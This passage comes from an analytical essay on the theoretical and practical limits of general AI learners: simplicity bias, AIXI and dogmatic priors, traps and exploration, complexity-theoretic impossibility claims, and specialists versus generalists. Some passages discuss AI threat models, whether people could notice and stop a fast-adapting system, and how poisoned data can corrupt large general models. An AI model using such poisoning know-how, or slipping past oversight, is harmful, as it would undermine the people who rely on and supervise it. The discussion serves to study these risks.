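The guarantee assumes that some computer program could generate the observations, or at least their probability distribution. Sterkenburg points out that this is an inductive assumption too, and hard to evaluate. The mixture inequality partly avoids this problem because it holds without any assumption about the world. Even if nature is not computable, no computable predictor can beat the mixture by more than a fixed number of bits. But the mixture is itself uncomputable, and the value of K(μ) depends on the choice of programming language.

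### Are real data and neural networks biased towards simplicity?

Idealised predictors matter to AI only if real data are simple and real learners prefer simple explanations. Goldblum and colleagues tested both. Using an ordinary compression program, they compressed a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, and a shuffled version of the same data to 837 megabytes. For a collection of recorded speech, the figures were 8.36 and 9.69 gigabytes. The difference shows that the savings came partly from order in the data and not just from a wasteful file format.

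The same researchers then gave a learner the wrong kind of data. A convolutional network is a design for images, with a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. They trained a small one on tables about subjects such as airline delays and clicks, and turned each feature into a pixel, so that neighbouring pixels had no special connection. To see how much simplicity could explain, they compressed the trained networks and used the following bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

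true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here K is the length of the compressed classifier in bits, and n is the number of training examples. For a classifier of 1,000 bits and 50,000 examples, the gap is at most 8.4 percentage points with 99% confidence. On the tables, the bound nearly matched the networks' error on new data. A preference for simple functions was therefore enough to explain most of the networks' success, even though their assumption about neighbours was useless. The experiment does not show that an image network does as well on tables as a method designed for them.

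Results from language models were more uneven. Goldblum and colleagues measured the probability that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave to number sequences generated by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas got longer, and the largest version favoured simple sequences more strongly than the smallest did. But GPT-3 had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text, which may have produced this preference.

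They therefore also tested untrained models. They had versions of GPT-2, an earlier model, generate 100,000 binary sequences of length 100, and measured each sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Sequences of coin flips averaged 98.36, untrained GPT-2 models about 98.0, and trained ones between 46 and 61. With so many samples, the untrained models' preference for simple sequences is statistically beyond doubt, but it lowers the average complexity by less than half a percent, so almost all of the trained models' preference in this test came from training.

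Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found a much stronger bias toward simple functions in other untrained networks. They studied functions that assign a 0 or a 1 to each of the 128 possible strings of seven bits. A network trained on 64 of the answers and predicted the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance. Networks did much better when the target was simple. In a network with random weights, the probability of a function with complexity K fell roughly as 2^(−K), while the number of such functions grows as 2^K. The two effects cancel, so complex functions are not more likely overall merely because there are more of them.

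Unlike most earlier work, the experiment also varied the strength of the bias toward simplicity. Mingard and colleagues used a type of network whose preference for simplicity weakens as its initial random weights become more spread out. The version with the weaker preference made many more errors on simple targets, and both versions did badly on very complex ones. Even the weaker preference made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. Networks that learned to recognise digits and small photographs showed the same pattern, although they were too large for the full calculation.

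This is good evidence that the bias causes generalisation, at least in small networks. It is compatible with the tiny preference of untrained GPT-2, because Mingard and colleagues looked at the function a network computes, while GPT-2 chose each symbol at random from its predicted probabilities, which adds noise to even a simple function. Mingard and colleagues also think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training process adds, so an inbuilt preference for simplicity would be only part of the explanation. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that the preference has another source, because the common practice of keeping a network's weights small during training is already a strong bias towards short programs.

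### Choosing between learners

Practitioners usually choose a learner to suit the problem, but Goldblum and colleagues argue that this choice can be automated, so the generality need not come from a human. Suppose a program trains 100 million candidate models and picks the one that does best on 20,000 held-out examples. They calculate with 99% confidence that the winner's error on new data will be less than 3.4 percentage points higher than its error on the held-out set. (Their formula gives 2.4 points.) The gap is small because, like the mixture bound, it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. They acknowledge that the procedure is impractical, because training 100 million serious models would be too expensive.

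In a more practical test, they combined a small image network, GoogLeNet, with a large one, ViT-B/16, and penalised use of the large one so that it contributed only where it improved the fit. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, GoogLeNet alone was right 93.8% of the time and ViT-B/16 alone 72.0%. On the much larger ImageNet, GoogLeNet scored 69.8% and ViT-B/16 81.1%. The combination matched the better network on both, with 93.9% and 81.1%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it scored 72.0%, below GoogLeNet's 75.2%. The combination also had to store and run both networks.

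### Where a preference for simplicity fails

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) disputes the idea that one bias suits every domain. Earlier work had traced the simplicity bias of standard networks largely to the activation function, a small formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Teney and colleagues used a program to search for better activation functions on more than 20 data sets. For image classification, the search found almost nothing better than ReLU, and when it started from ReLU, it arrived at a function very similar to a widely used variant.

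On 16 real data sets of tables, by contrast, standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, an older method that splits data with a series of yes-or-no questions. With the new activation functions, the networks closed the gap by learning more complex functions. One explanation is that a small change in a table, such as a different day of the week, can change the answer abruptly, while two similar images usually show the same thing. The search also found activation functions that did better than ReLU when the networks had to predict a number instead of a category.

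These results count against the claim that the built-in bias of today's networks is best for everything. They count less clearly against a preference for short programs, because Teney and colleagues measured complexity by how much a network's output varies along a line between data points. A rule that gives one answer on weekdays and another at weekends varies a lot by this measure, but it can be written in one line of code. The two sets of findings are compatible, because image networks could do reasonably well on Goldblum's tables without matching a better-suited method.

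The preference for simplicity can also mislead a learner when conditions change between training and use. A standard example is a network trained to tell water birds from land birds. Most photographs of water birds have water in the background, so "look for water" is a simple rule that usually works, but it fails on a photograph of a duck on a lawn. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends being suspicious of very simple solutions to problems that have long been hard to solve, since these solutions probably rely on such shortcuts.

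More data can help with this or make it worse. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as a learner that minimises

L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the length of rule p in bits, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of bits the rule loses per example compared with perfect knowledge of the probabilities. Suppose the background rule takes 100 bits and loses 0.3 bits per example, while a rule about feathers and beaks takes 1,000 bits and loses 0.1. The learner switches to the better rule after 4,500 examples, when the savings repay the extra 900 bits. But suppose there is also a 10,000-bit rule that works out where each photograph was taken, uses local quirks and loses only 0.05. After 180,000 examples the learner switches to that one, which may fail in a new location.

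Marty and colleagues call simplicity bias "a double-edged sword" for this reason. In their experiments on handwritten digits with misleading colours and watermarks added, networks moved between rules in the order the model predicts. Real photographs contain many more cues, so the experiments are better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular threshold. Through this mechanism, a learner can have enough data to perform well in training and still learn a rule that does not carry over to new conditions.

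An opponent can create such changes deliberately. The mixture bound covers every sequence, so even an opponent cannot make the mixture do much worse than its best specialist. But the opponent can look for problems that defeat the whole pool, and Putnam's construction shows that every computable predictor has one that defeats it. Goldblum's error bound does not apply here, because it assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data.

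### Does compressible data mean that one learner is enough?

Evidence that real data are compressible doesn't by itself show that one learner can handle them all. A data set may have a short program that the learner can't find. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator, for example, has a very short program but looks patternless to anyone who doesn't know the starting value. Two compressible data sets can also have nothing in common, so the learner has to start from scratch on each. And people mostly publish data sets on which learning works, so the published ones may be simpler than the problems people face.

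Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, raise the deeper objection that the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the world look like a familiar principle of method. Classical learning theory links good generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models, meaning the class is too inflexible to fit arbitrary data. Modern networks do not meet this condition, because they can memorise random labels. Defenders of these networks appeal instead to the simplicity of the particular model that training selects. But Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for individual models, and which model counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it.

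This leads to the charge of circularity. If the main evidence that the world is simple is that networks succeed, then explaining their success by the world's simplicity has no independent support. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that success may be evidence of a simple world but deny that this explains the success.

Goldblum's bound partly avoids this objection. It holds for any source of data, simple or not, as long as the researchers choose the description language in advance and the examples are drawn independently from one source. If a network then fits the data and compresses well, the bound implies that it will also do well on more data from that source. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible, which is again an assumption about the problem. They are right before training, but afterwards anyone can check compressibility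 by compressing the model. The assumption is needed only to predict that the next data set will be compressible too, which is an ordinary induction from past data sets.

How widely the forecast applies depends on where the simplicity comes from. Sterkenburg and colleagues compare three possibilities. If the world itself is simple, the bias should work in untried fields too. If people make data simple by how they collect and organise it, a learner may do badly on unprepared data, although internet text needs little preparation and networks learn it well. If each domain has its own kind of regularity, as recent work on the statistics of photographs suggests, success in one domain is only weak evidence of success in another.

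Teney's results support the last possibility, at least for the biases of current networks. But a general learner does not need one bias that is best everywhere. It is enough that some bias within its reach suits each domain and that it has the resources to search for it. Teney's program found a suitable bias for each data set from the data alone, and the selection bound shows that choosing among many candidates adds little error.

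## Which formal limits do constrain a broad learner?

The guarantees for mixtures and for choosing between models cover learners that only predict, and they take the candidate models and the computing power as given. Other theorems address how much a broad predictor has to contain, what changes when a learner must also act, and how long the computation takes. These theorems are harder to dismiss than the no-free-lunch theorems because they don't rely on patternless problems. They hold even if a computer program could generate every problem the learner will face.

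### How complex must a broad predictor be?

For every computable predictor, Putnam's construction gives a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. Shane Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, a 2006 paper, worked out how complex this sequence is. A program that generates it needs only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to flip each answer, so the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence about as complex as itself. It follows that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex:

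if p learns every sequence with K ≤ n, then K(p) > n − c

Here p is the predictor and c is a constant that does not depend on p or n. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. The theorem holds even for a predictor with unlimited data, memory and time, so a faster computer would not remove the limit.

The bound is nearly tight, because Legg also describes a predictor only slightly longer than n bits that learns all these sequences. It runs every program of up to n bits and predicts with one that matches the data so far. Some programs get stuck and never produce another symbol, and no general method can identify them. The predictor must therefore be given the number of programs that do not get stuck, so that it can tell when to stop waiting. This number takes about n bits to write down and cannot be learned from the sequence.

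This limit on breadth is less severe than it sounds, because the sequences that require such knowledge are very unusual. One short program can learn any repeating block, however long and complicated the block is. Legg proves the much stronger result that a single short program can learn every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to generate, for all large enough n. The sequences that need a complex predictor are therefore practically impossible to compute, and a learner is unlikely to meet them.

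The short program needs a vast amount of computation to be this broad. After 100 symbols, it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2^101 steps each, or about 6 × 10^60 steps in total. A machine that performed 10^18 steps per second would need more than 10^25 times the age of the universe to finish. A learner on real hardware can't search like this, so its breadth has to be built or learned piece by piece, by storing what it or its designers have already discovered about each domain. It needs this stored knowledge even for ordinary sequences, not just for the few extreme ones where Legg's theorem makes it unavoidable.

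Storage is not much of an obstacle. A neural network with a billion 16-bit weights has room for 16 billion bits, and training rather than its programmers sets nearly all of them.

Legg notes that a similar theorem holds if complexity includes computing time, since flipping the predictor's answer takes almost no time. A predictor with a fixed time budget must fail on some sequence that takes only slightly longer to generate. This version applies to real computers, but the sequence is again built to defeat that particular predictor.

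His last result is that, for any fixed set of mathematical axioms, there is a level of complexity beyond which nobody can prove that a given predictor learns every sequence up to that level, even when it does. He puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language, and concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This limits what people can know in advance about a broad learner without limiting its abilities.

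### Can a universal agent start from a neutral prior?

A learner that acts has a further problem, because its choices affect what it sees. The best-known theoretical model of such a learner is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step, the agent chooses an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and, like Solomonoff induction, gives simpler hypotheses more weight. It discards those that contradict what it has seen, then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less. Hutter argued in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that AIXI could learn any learnable task, and would probably do so better than any other unbiased agent. But AIXI is a mathematical definition, and no computer could run it.

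In 2007, Legg and Hutter used the same idea to define a universal measure of intelligence. They took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and scored an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ_ν w(ν) × V(π, ν)

V(π, ν) is the agent's expected reward in environment ν, on a scale from 0 to 1, and w(ν) is that environment's weight. AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction.

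The weights depend on a reference machine, which is in effect the programming language that defines K. This choice matters little for prediction. A translator between two languages has a fixed length, so changing languages adds at most a fixed number of errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that AIXI has no such guarantee.

Leike and Hutter's proof starts with any computable policy, however foolish, such as doing nothing. It then adds an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. A suitable reference machine gives this environment a very large weight. While the agent follows the policy, it sees the same observations as it would in a normal environment, so it never gets evidence against the threat. If the agent gives the threat a probability of about 99%,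 deviating has an expected value of at most 0.0099, because it earns reward only if the threat isn't real. AIXI will therefore do nothing if it expects doing nothing to yield more than 0.01. Leike and Hutter call this kind of prior dogmatic.

With such a prior, AIXI can score almost as low as any agent can on a measure that uses an ordinary reference machine. The measure can be manipulated in the same way, since for any computable policy, even doing nothing, some reference machine gives that policy a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. With such a prior, AIXI can also fail at simple prediction. If the policy gets every third bit right and the others wrong, AIXI will follow it and do worse than random guessing.

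Leike and Hutter agree that these reference machines are unnatural, but excluding them on that ground requires a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, and nobody has found one. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard language is not enough, because the bad machine in the example above needs only 7 extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary one. The requirement also leaves open which language should be the standard.

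The result rules out a neutral measure of intelligence and an agent that is best whatever its starting assumptions, but it does not show that agents with sensible assumptions do badly. Bill Hibbard points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that agents that start with substantial knowledge about the Earth would do better on Earth than AIXI, and that nobody should want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Leike and Hutter also find that the problem goes away for an agent that cares only about its next reward, because it ignores threats about the future, and that it can go away in environments where every mistake is reversible.

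A milder version of the problem does affect real agents. AIXI learns to predict the results of actions it takes, but not of those it never tries. An early false belief can therefore last indefinitely if it keeps AIXI from taking the action that would refute it. A system trained on records of what people have tried is less prone to this problem than AIXI, which has only its own experience.

### What happens when mistakes are permanent?

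More exploration would correct a dogmatic prior, but exploration is dangerous if some mistakes are permanent. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. In one possible world, the left door leads to the maximum reward of 1 forever and the right door leads to nothing. In another, the doors are swapped. An agent that picks the left door with probability p has an expected reward of p in the first world and 1 − p in the second, so no agent can expect more than ½ in both. Opening a door reveals which world the agent is in, but the agent can't then change its choice. No agent can therefore learn to do well in every environment that contains traps.

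Much research on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, rules out traps by assuming that the agent can always return to any earlier state. Theorists who drop that assumption use a less demanding standard called asymptotic optimality. An agent meets it if, in every computable environment, it eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position. Even an agent in a trap can meet this standard, because nothing it could do there would help. The strong form requires the gap between the agent and the best policy to shrink to zero, while the weak form requires this only on average over time. Leike and Hutter listed the strong form as impossible, but *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced an agent called Inq that achieves it, as long as it looks only a bounded distance ahead.

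Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this modest standard is dangerous to the agent. They assume that the true environment offers no way of getting near-maximal reward forever. They then prove that, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent and any event, with probability 1 either the event happens or it becomes inaccessible, which means that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable chances to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated. Weak asymptotic optimality leads to nearly the same result.

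The proof works because the agent can never rule out a hidden reward. Suppose it has tried some course of action a thousand times without benefit. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but in it attempt 1,001 leads to the maximum reward forever. An agent with a guarantee for every computable environment cannot ignore this one, so it must keep retrying everything forever. If each attempt at something dangerous has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts.

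Cohen, or one of his two coauthors, recalls an example of the kind of question such an agent has to test. As a child, he wondered whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and never tried, so he could never settle the matter.

How much the theorem limits an agent depends on what "incapacitated" means. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power to become unable to destroy itself, and they compare this to mental hospitals taking away patients' pens. This interpretation is plausible but isn't part of the theorem, which would also apply to an agent that had made itself perfectly safe. The theorem also sets no deadline, so an agent could do a great deal before it was destroyed or incapacitated.

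The result rules out an agent that is guaranteed to master a dangerous world it starts out knowing nothing about, but an agent can still be broadly competent while leaving some things untried. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, and Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a simplified version of it sensibly stops exploring. One button always gives a reward of ½. A second gives nothing at first but may at some unknown time start giving 1 forever. The agent has good reason to try the second button at the start. If it tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing, the chance that the button will ever give a reward has fallen to about 1 in 103, and another try is no longer worth the lost reward.

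A proposed agent called Mentee lets a mentor choose its actions whenever it needs to explore. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and hardly ever asks for help. This guarantee holds only if the agent looks a bounded distance ahead, and the agent's safety depends on a mentor who avoids disasters. Human records are a rough substitute for a mentor, since a system can learn from them which mushrooms are poisonous without eating any, but they help less with dangers nobody has met yet.

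### Does worst-case hardness limit AI?

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A problem is tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its cube. If the number of steps grows exponentially, even moderately large cases can take too long to solve. Some people see this as a reason to doubt fears of superintelligence. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that these fears rest on a notion of intelligence with no technical definition, and that computational hardness is a better basis for judging what AI can do.

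Planning is a natural test, because a goal-directed agent has to plan. In the standard version of the problem, a list of true-or-false facts describes the world, and each action changes some of them. The planner must decide whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal. This problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem in the class NP, and every known general method takes exponential time in the worst case. With 100 facts, there are about 10^30 possible states. Even the shortest plan can be too long to carry out. For example, solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 64 discs takes at least 2^64 − 1 moves, or about 585 billion years at one move per second.

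But the worst case is a poor guide to ordinary cases. A courier with 100 parcels also faces about 10^30 combinations of delivered and undelivered parcels, yet delivers them all by evening, because most deliveries don't interfere with one another and a reasonably short route is good enough. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a related argument from the frame problem, roughly the problem of working out what an action changes and what it leaves alone. This problem is intractable in general, but a machine would not have to solve it exactly every time. Guerzhoy (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that nobody claims humans do.

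The same gap exists in mathematics. In *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), Dean and Naibo defend the view that finding proofs is inherently difficult because the general problem is provably hard. They accept that this hardness would matter less if the cases people care about were much easier than the worst case, and that it would be "highly germane" if automated methods had settled a longstanding open question. By late 2026, AI had helped to settle several such questions.

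The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and argues that complexity theory has no practical implications for what AI can do, because its results mostly concern fully general methods applied to ever-larger problems. This is nearly right, but cryptography is an exception. Modern encryption relies on problems that seem hard in almost every case, not just the worst one. If they are, even a very intelligent system could not decrypt a well-protected message by reasoning alone, although it might be able to steal the key.

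### Is it intractable to learn human-like behaviour?

The most ambitious argument from complexity concerns learning itself. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating human-like or human-level cognition by learning from data is intractable. It concludes that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that only looks like a human mind.

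They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She must find an algorithm A, no longer than some limit, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

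B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set a human might show in situation s, and n is the size of the situation's description. If humans might do 10 of 1,000 possible things in a situation, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the algorithm has to beat this by a margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as situations get larger, but no faster than some power of 1/n. She doesn't have to find such an algorithm every time, as long as her chance of finding one is not negligible.

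The proof links her task to a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. In Hirahara's problem, someone receives labelled examples and a promise that one of two things is true: either a short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to say which. If Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method, she could run it on these examples and test the result on new ones. A result better than chance would mean that the perfect program exists. Her method would then solve a problem that has no efficient solution, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that it can't exist. (Like most results of this type, the conclusion assumes an unproven but widely held conjecture related to P ≠ NP.)

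Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found a gap in this argument (*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, 2024). D first stands for the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it stands for any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on Hirahara's examples, which need not resemble human behaviour, and then it would not solve his problem. The proof therefore shows only that no efficient method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

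Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels of the ImageNet photographs. Every step is still valid, so the proof would show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, although neural networks have done it since 2012. The proof would also apply to telling bright images from dark ones, which is trivial. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a logic puzzle hard because it belongs to a class that contains hard puzzles.

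Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty, since their imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, has better data than any real engineer. Guerzhoy replies that they made her task easier in some ways but may have made it harder in others by requiring her method to work on any efficiently sampled distribution. He also considers a defence he finds implied in their paper and in a social media post by Iris van Rooij, that the restriction to efficiently sampled distributions is significant. The restriction still allows distributions full of strings no human would produce, and others that depend on cryptographic functions designed to be unlearnable.

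Pointing out that humans can carry out algorithms whose results are hard to learn from examples may not repair the proof. People usually need pen and paper for this, and the task may become much easier if the learner can see the written steps. The learner may also have seen computer code for these algorithms. Any learner would fail to break a code whose secret key it never saw, but this has nothing to do with human cognition. Guerzhoy thinks a valid proof would also need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour and would have to account for inductive biases suited to that behaviour. He does not claim to have shown that the learning task is tractable.

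His objection is decisive against the published proof. It also undermines the paper's claim that a piecemeal approach must fail. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if engineers could tractably build the parts of human cognition and combine them, they could tractably build the whole, which the theorem rules out. This argument fails without the theorem.

Guerzhoy also argued in 2026 that, because humans are the product of a physical process, if no such process could tractably produce creatures with human-level language, then either P = NP or human existence is an exponentially unlikely accident. This argument is weaker than his earlier objection because evolution had billions of years and a whole planet to work with, and a problem can be intractable in general but solvable at one particular size. Neither this argument nor the example of the human brain shows that engineers can reach human-level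 ability with modest resources by training on human data.

Landgrebe and Smith defend a different kind of impossibility claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that human intelligence depends on the brain as a complex system, that mathematics cannot model such systems accurately enough, and that computers can run only mathematical models. Even if they are right about brains, their conclusion follows only if a machine must model a brain accurately to match what the brain does. Chess programs beat grandmasters without modeling a grandmaster's brain, and an approximate model is often good enough for practical purposes.

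### Which limits bind at human breadth?

Most of these theorems apply only to a learner that must handle every member of some class, such as every sequence up to a given complexity, every computable environment or every distribution that a computer can sample. Humans do not meet any of these standards, so a machine could fail them all and still match human breadth. The theorems also do not set a limit just above that level, since none contains a quantity that separates human abilities from slightly greater ones.

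The limits that do constrain a learner as broad as a human come from the practical difficulties behind the theorems. Such a learner needs knowledge of each domain, so it will be weak where data are scarce and experiments are slow. It also can't safely learn by trial and error where a mistake is permanent and nobody has made it before. Simulations help if they are accurate, and an agent with many copies can survive losing some of them. Neither helps much with an action that the agent can attempt only once and can't realistically simulate.

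Exponential problems matter most for systems well above the human level. If a task of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, a machine a million times faster than its rival can handle a task only about 20 units larger in the same time. If the task takes n³ steps, the faster machine can handle one 100 times as large. Superhuman computing power would bring a large advantage in some domains and almost none in others. It would probably add almost nothing to weather forecasts months ahead, because small errors in the initial measurements grow exponentially, but help much more with finding flaws in ordinary software, because the programs people write are far from the worst case.

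## Do specialised systems outperform general ones?

None of these theorems settles the weaker version of the argument, in which general systems are possible but perform worse than specialists at each job. Whether they do depends on how much a learner gains or loses by covering many fields at once. Richards predicted in 2022 that specialists would outperform general systems, relying on the transfer results from Gato. By late 2026, general models were good enough to compare with specialists on the specialists' own tasks.

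### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues argue from finite resources. A learner can spend its energy on one task or divide it among many, and the share for each task approaches zero as the number of tasks grows without limit. They see the same pressure in biology, where a generalist organism has traits that suit several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them, and in markets, where firms that fall below the required standard disappear. They expect AI models that fall below the standard to disappear too.

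This is a good argument against mastering infinitely many tasks, but no threat model requires that. With a thousand tasks, each is limited to a thousandth of the learner's resources only if nothing learned on one task helps with another. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore also appeal to negative transfer, where training on one task makes a learner worse at another. This can happen because the tasks share limited room in the network or require opposite changes to the same weights, the numbers adjusted during training.

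Two tasks conflict when they require opposite changes to the same weight. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and its error is (w − 1)² on task A and (w − 3)² on task B. A specialist in either task can reduce its error to zero. A model that uses the same weight for both has the lowest total error at w = 2, where its error is 1 on each task and any change that helps with one hurts the other. The conflict disappears if the model can distinguish the tasks and has another weight to store the difference between the two values. It can then use 1 for task A and 1 + 2 for task B, with no error on either.

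Many large models do something similar. In a mixture-of-experts network, some layers contain many sub-networks, and a small router sends each piece of the input to some of them. Goldfeder and colleagues treat this as an admission by engineers that uniform sharing doesn't work, since such a model seems general but owes its best performance to specialisation inside it. But routing also saves computation, because each piece of input passes through only a fraction of the weights, so the design's popularity is not clear evidence of negative transfer.

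Their main example is AlphaFold, which set a new standard of accuracy in 2021 using training and a network design specific to protein structures. They doubt that a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry would match a specialist at proteins "unless it internally recovers specialization". This exception makes the claim hard to test, because if a general model did match AlphaFold, a defender could always credit specialised parts inside it. For a threat model, what matters is that a system can both hack computers and negotiate with people, whether or not it uses specialised parts for each.

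Goldfeder and colleagues think specialised systems need little human expertise. They accept the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, that methods which improve with more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a domain. They argue that engineers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a protein system, but that the system will still benefit from focusing on proteins. GPT-4b micro, a protein model that OpenAI announced in 2025, fits this description. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, larger models trained on larger sets of protein data improved predictably, as language models do.

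### What does the goal of adaptability concede?

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system meets this goal if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They leave open what counts as useful. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills.

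Here they concede most of what a defender of AGI wants. Broad generality includes the ability to become competent at most real-world problems, and their goal is more demanding because it covers every human task and requires superhuman performance. They call the system specialised because it need not have all these skills at once.

The difference between having a skill and being able to learn it matters more when learning is slow. If a system knew no chemistry on Monday but surpassed every chemist by Friday, its initial ignorance would offer little reassurance about chemical weapons. If the same system needed a year of training, new laboratory data and a large computing cluster, people would have many chances to notice and stop it. The speed of adaptation, which Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to maximise, therefore also affects how dangerous such a system would be.

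Their goal is also hard to reconcile with their argument from finite resources. A learner that adapts quickly to every human task needs an inductive bias that suits all of them. They propose to get this bias from self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data by predicting some parts from others, and from world models, which are learned representations that predict how the environment responds to actions. Both proposals rely on human tasks having a lot of structure in common, and a generalist needs the same thing.

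They might reply that the system they have in mind is a collection of models and not a single one. They do reject the idea of one architecture for everything, and they want engineers to build strong specialists and combine them where necessary. But some part of the collection would have to decide which specialists to train and when to use them, and that part would need broad knowledge. (Whether a group of specialists could be dangerous without such a part is a separate matter.)

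### The statistical case for pooling

Training on many tasks can also make a learner better at each. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) argue that AI systems should be specialised, but they first present the case against specialisation. The strongest statistical argument in that case is Stein's paradox, which they think may help explain why models keep improving with more data of all sorts.

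Suppose ten laboratories each measure a different quantity once, and each measurement has a random error with a variance of 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. The expected squared error is then 1 per quantity, or 10 in total. The statistician Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that, with three or more quantities, some other method always has a lower expected total. A standard one multiplies every measurement by

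1 − 8/S

where S is the sum of the ten squared measurements, and 8 is the number of quantities minus two. If S is 20, every estimate is 60% of the measurement. If all ten true values are 0, the expected total error falls from 10 to 2, and if they are all 1, it falls to about 6.2. The method works even if the quantities have nothing to do with one another. Random errors add 10 to the sum of squares on average, so the measurements as a group are too spread out, and the ten together give a better idea of how far to shrink them than any one could alone.

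However, the guarantee covers only the total error. Suppose nine of the true values are 0 and the tenth is 4. The expected total error is then about 7.2, still below the 10 expected without pooling. The expected error is about 0.47 for each of the nine but 2.9 for the tenth, almost three times what the tenth laboratory would have had alone. Pooling therefore makes sense for someone who needs all ten estimates, but not for someone who needs only the tenth. Pooling also helps most when the true values are close together, so even here the size of the benefit depends on how much the problems have in common.

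El-Mhamdi and colleagues find the paradox compelling but object that it covers only information and leaves out computation. A method that learns from everything may need far more resources than one that learns from a single field. They point out that scientists have organised themselves into specialised communities. This objection is weaker for AI than for people, because a company can train a general model once and then run copies for millions of users, whereas every new scientist needs years of training.

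They also object that the paradox assumes honest data. Anyone who can insert false data into the pool can affect everyone's estimates. If one of the ten laboratories falsely reported a value of 100, S would exceed 10,000 and the multiplier would be almost exactly 1, so the other nine would lose nearly all the benefit of pooling. The harm can be worse in real systems such as recommendation algorithms, which learn from all users' behaviour together. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say this has given fake accounts enormous influence over what billions of people see. They argue that large general models are especially vulnerable, because the main defence is to remove unusual-looking data points. When a model has very many parameters and learns from a wide mix of web pages, honest data points already differ greatly from one another, so malicious ones can go unnoticed.

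This is a good reason to prefer specialists where security matters. It doesn't show that general models perform worse in ordinary use, or that companies will stop building them. If companies build them anyway, the vulnerability adds to the danger.

### Hurricanes and proteins

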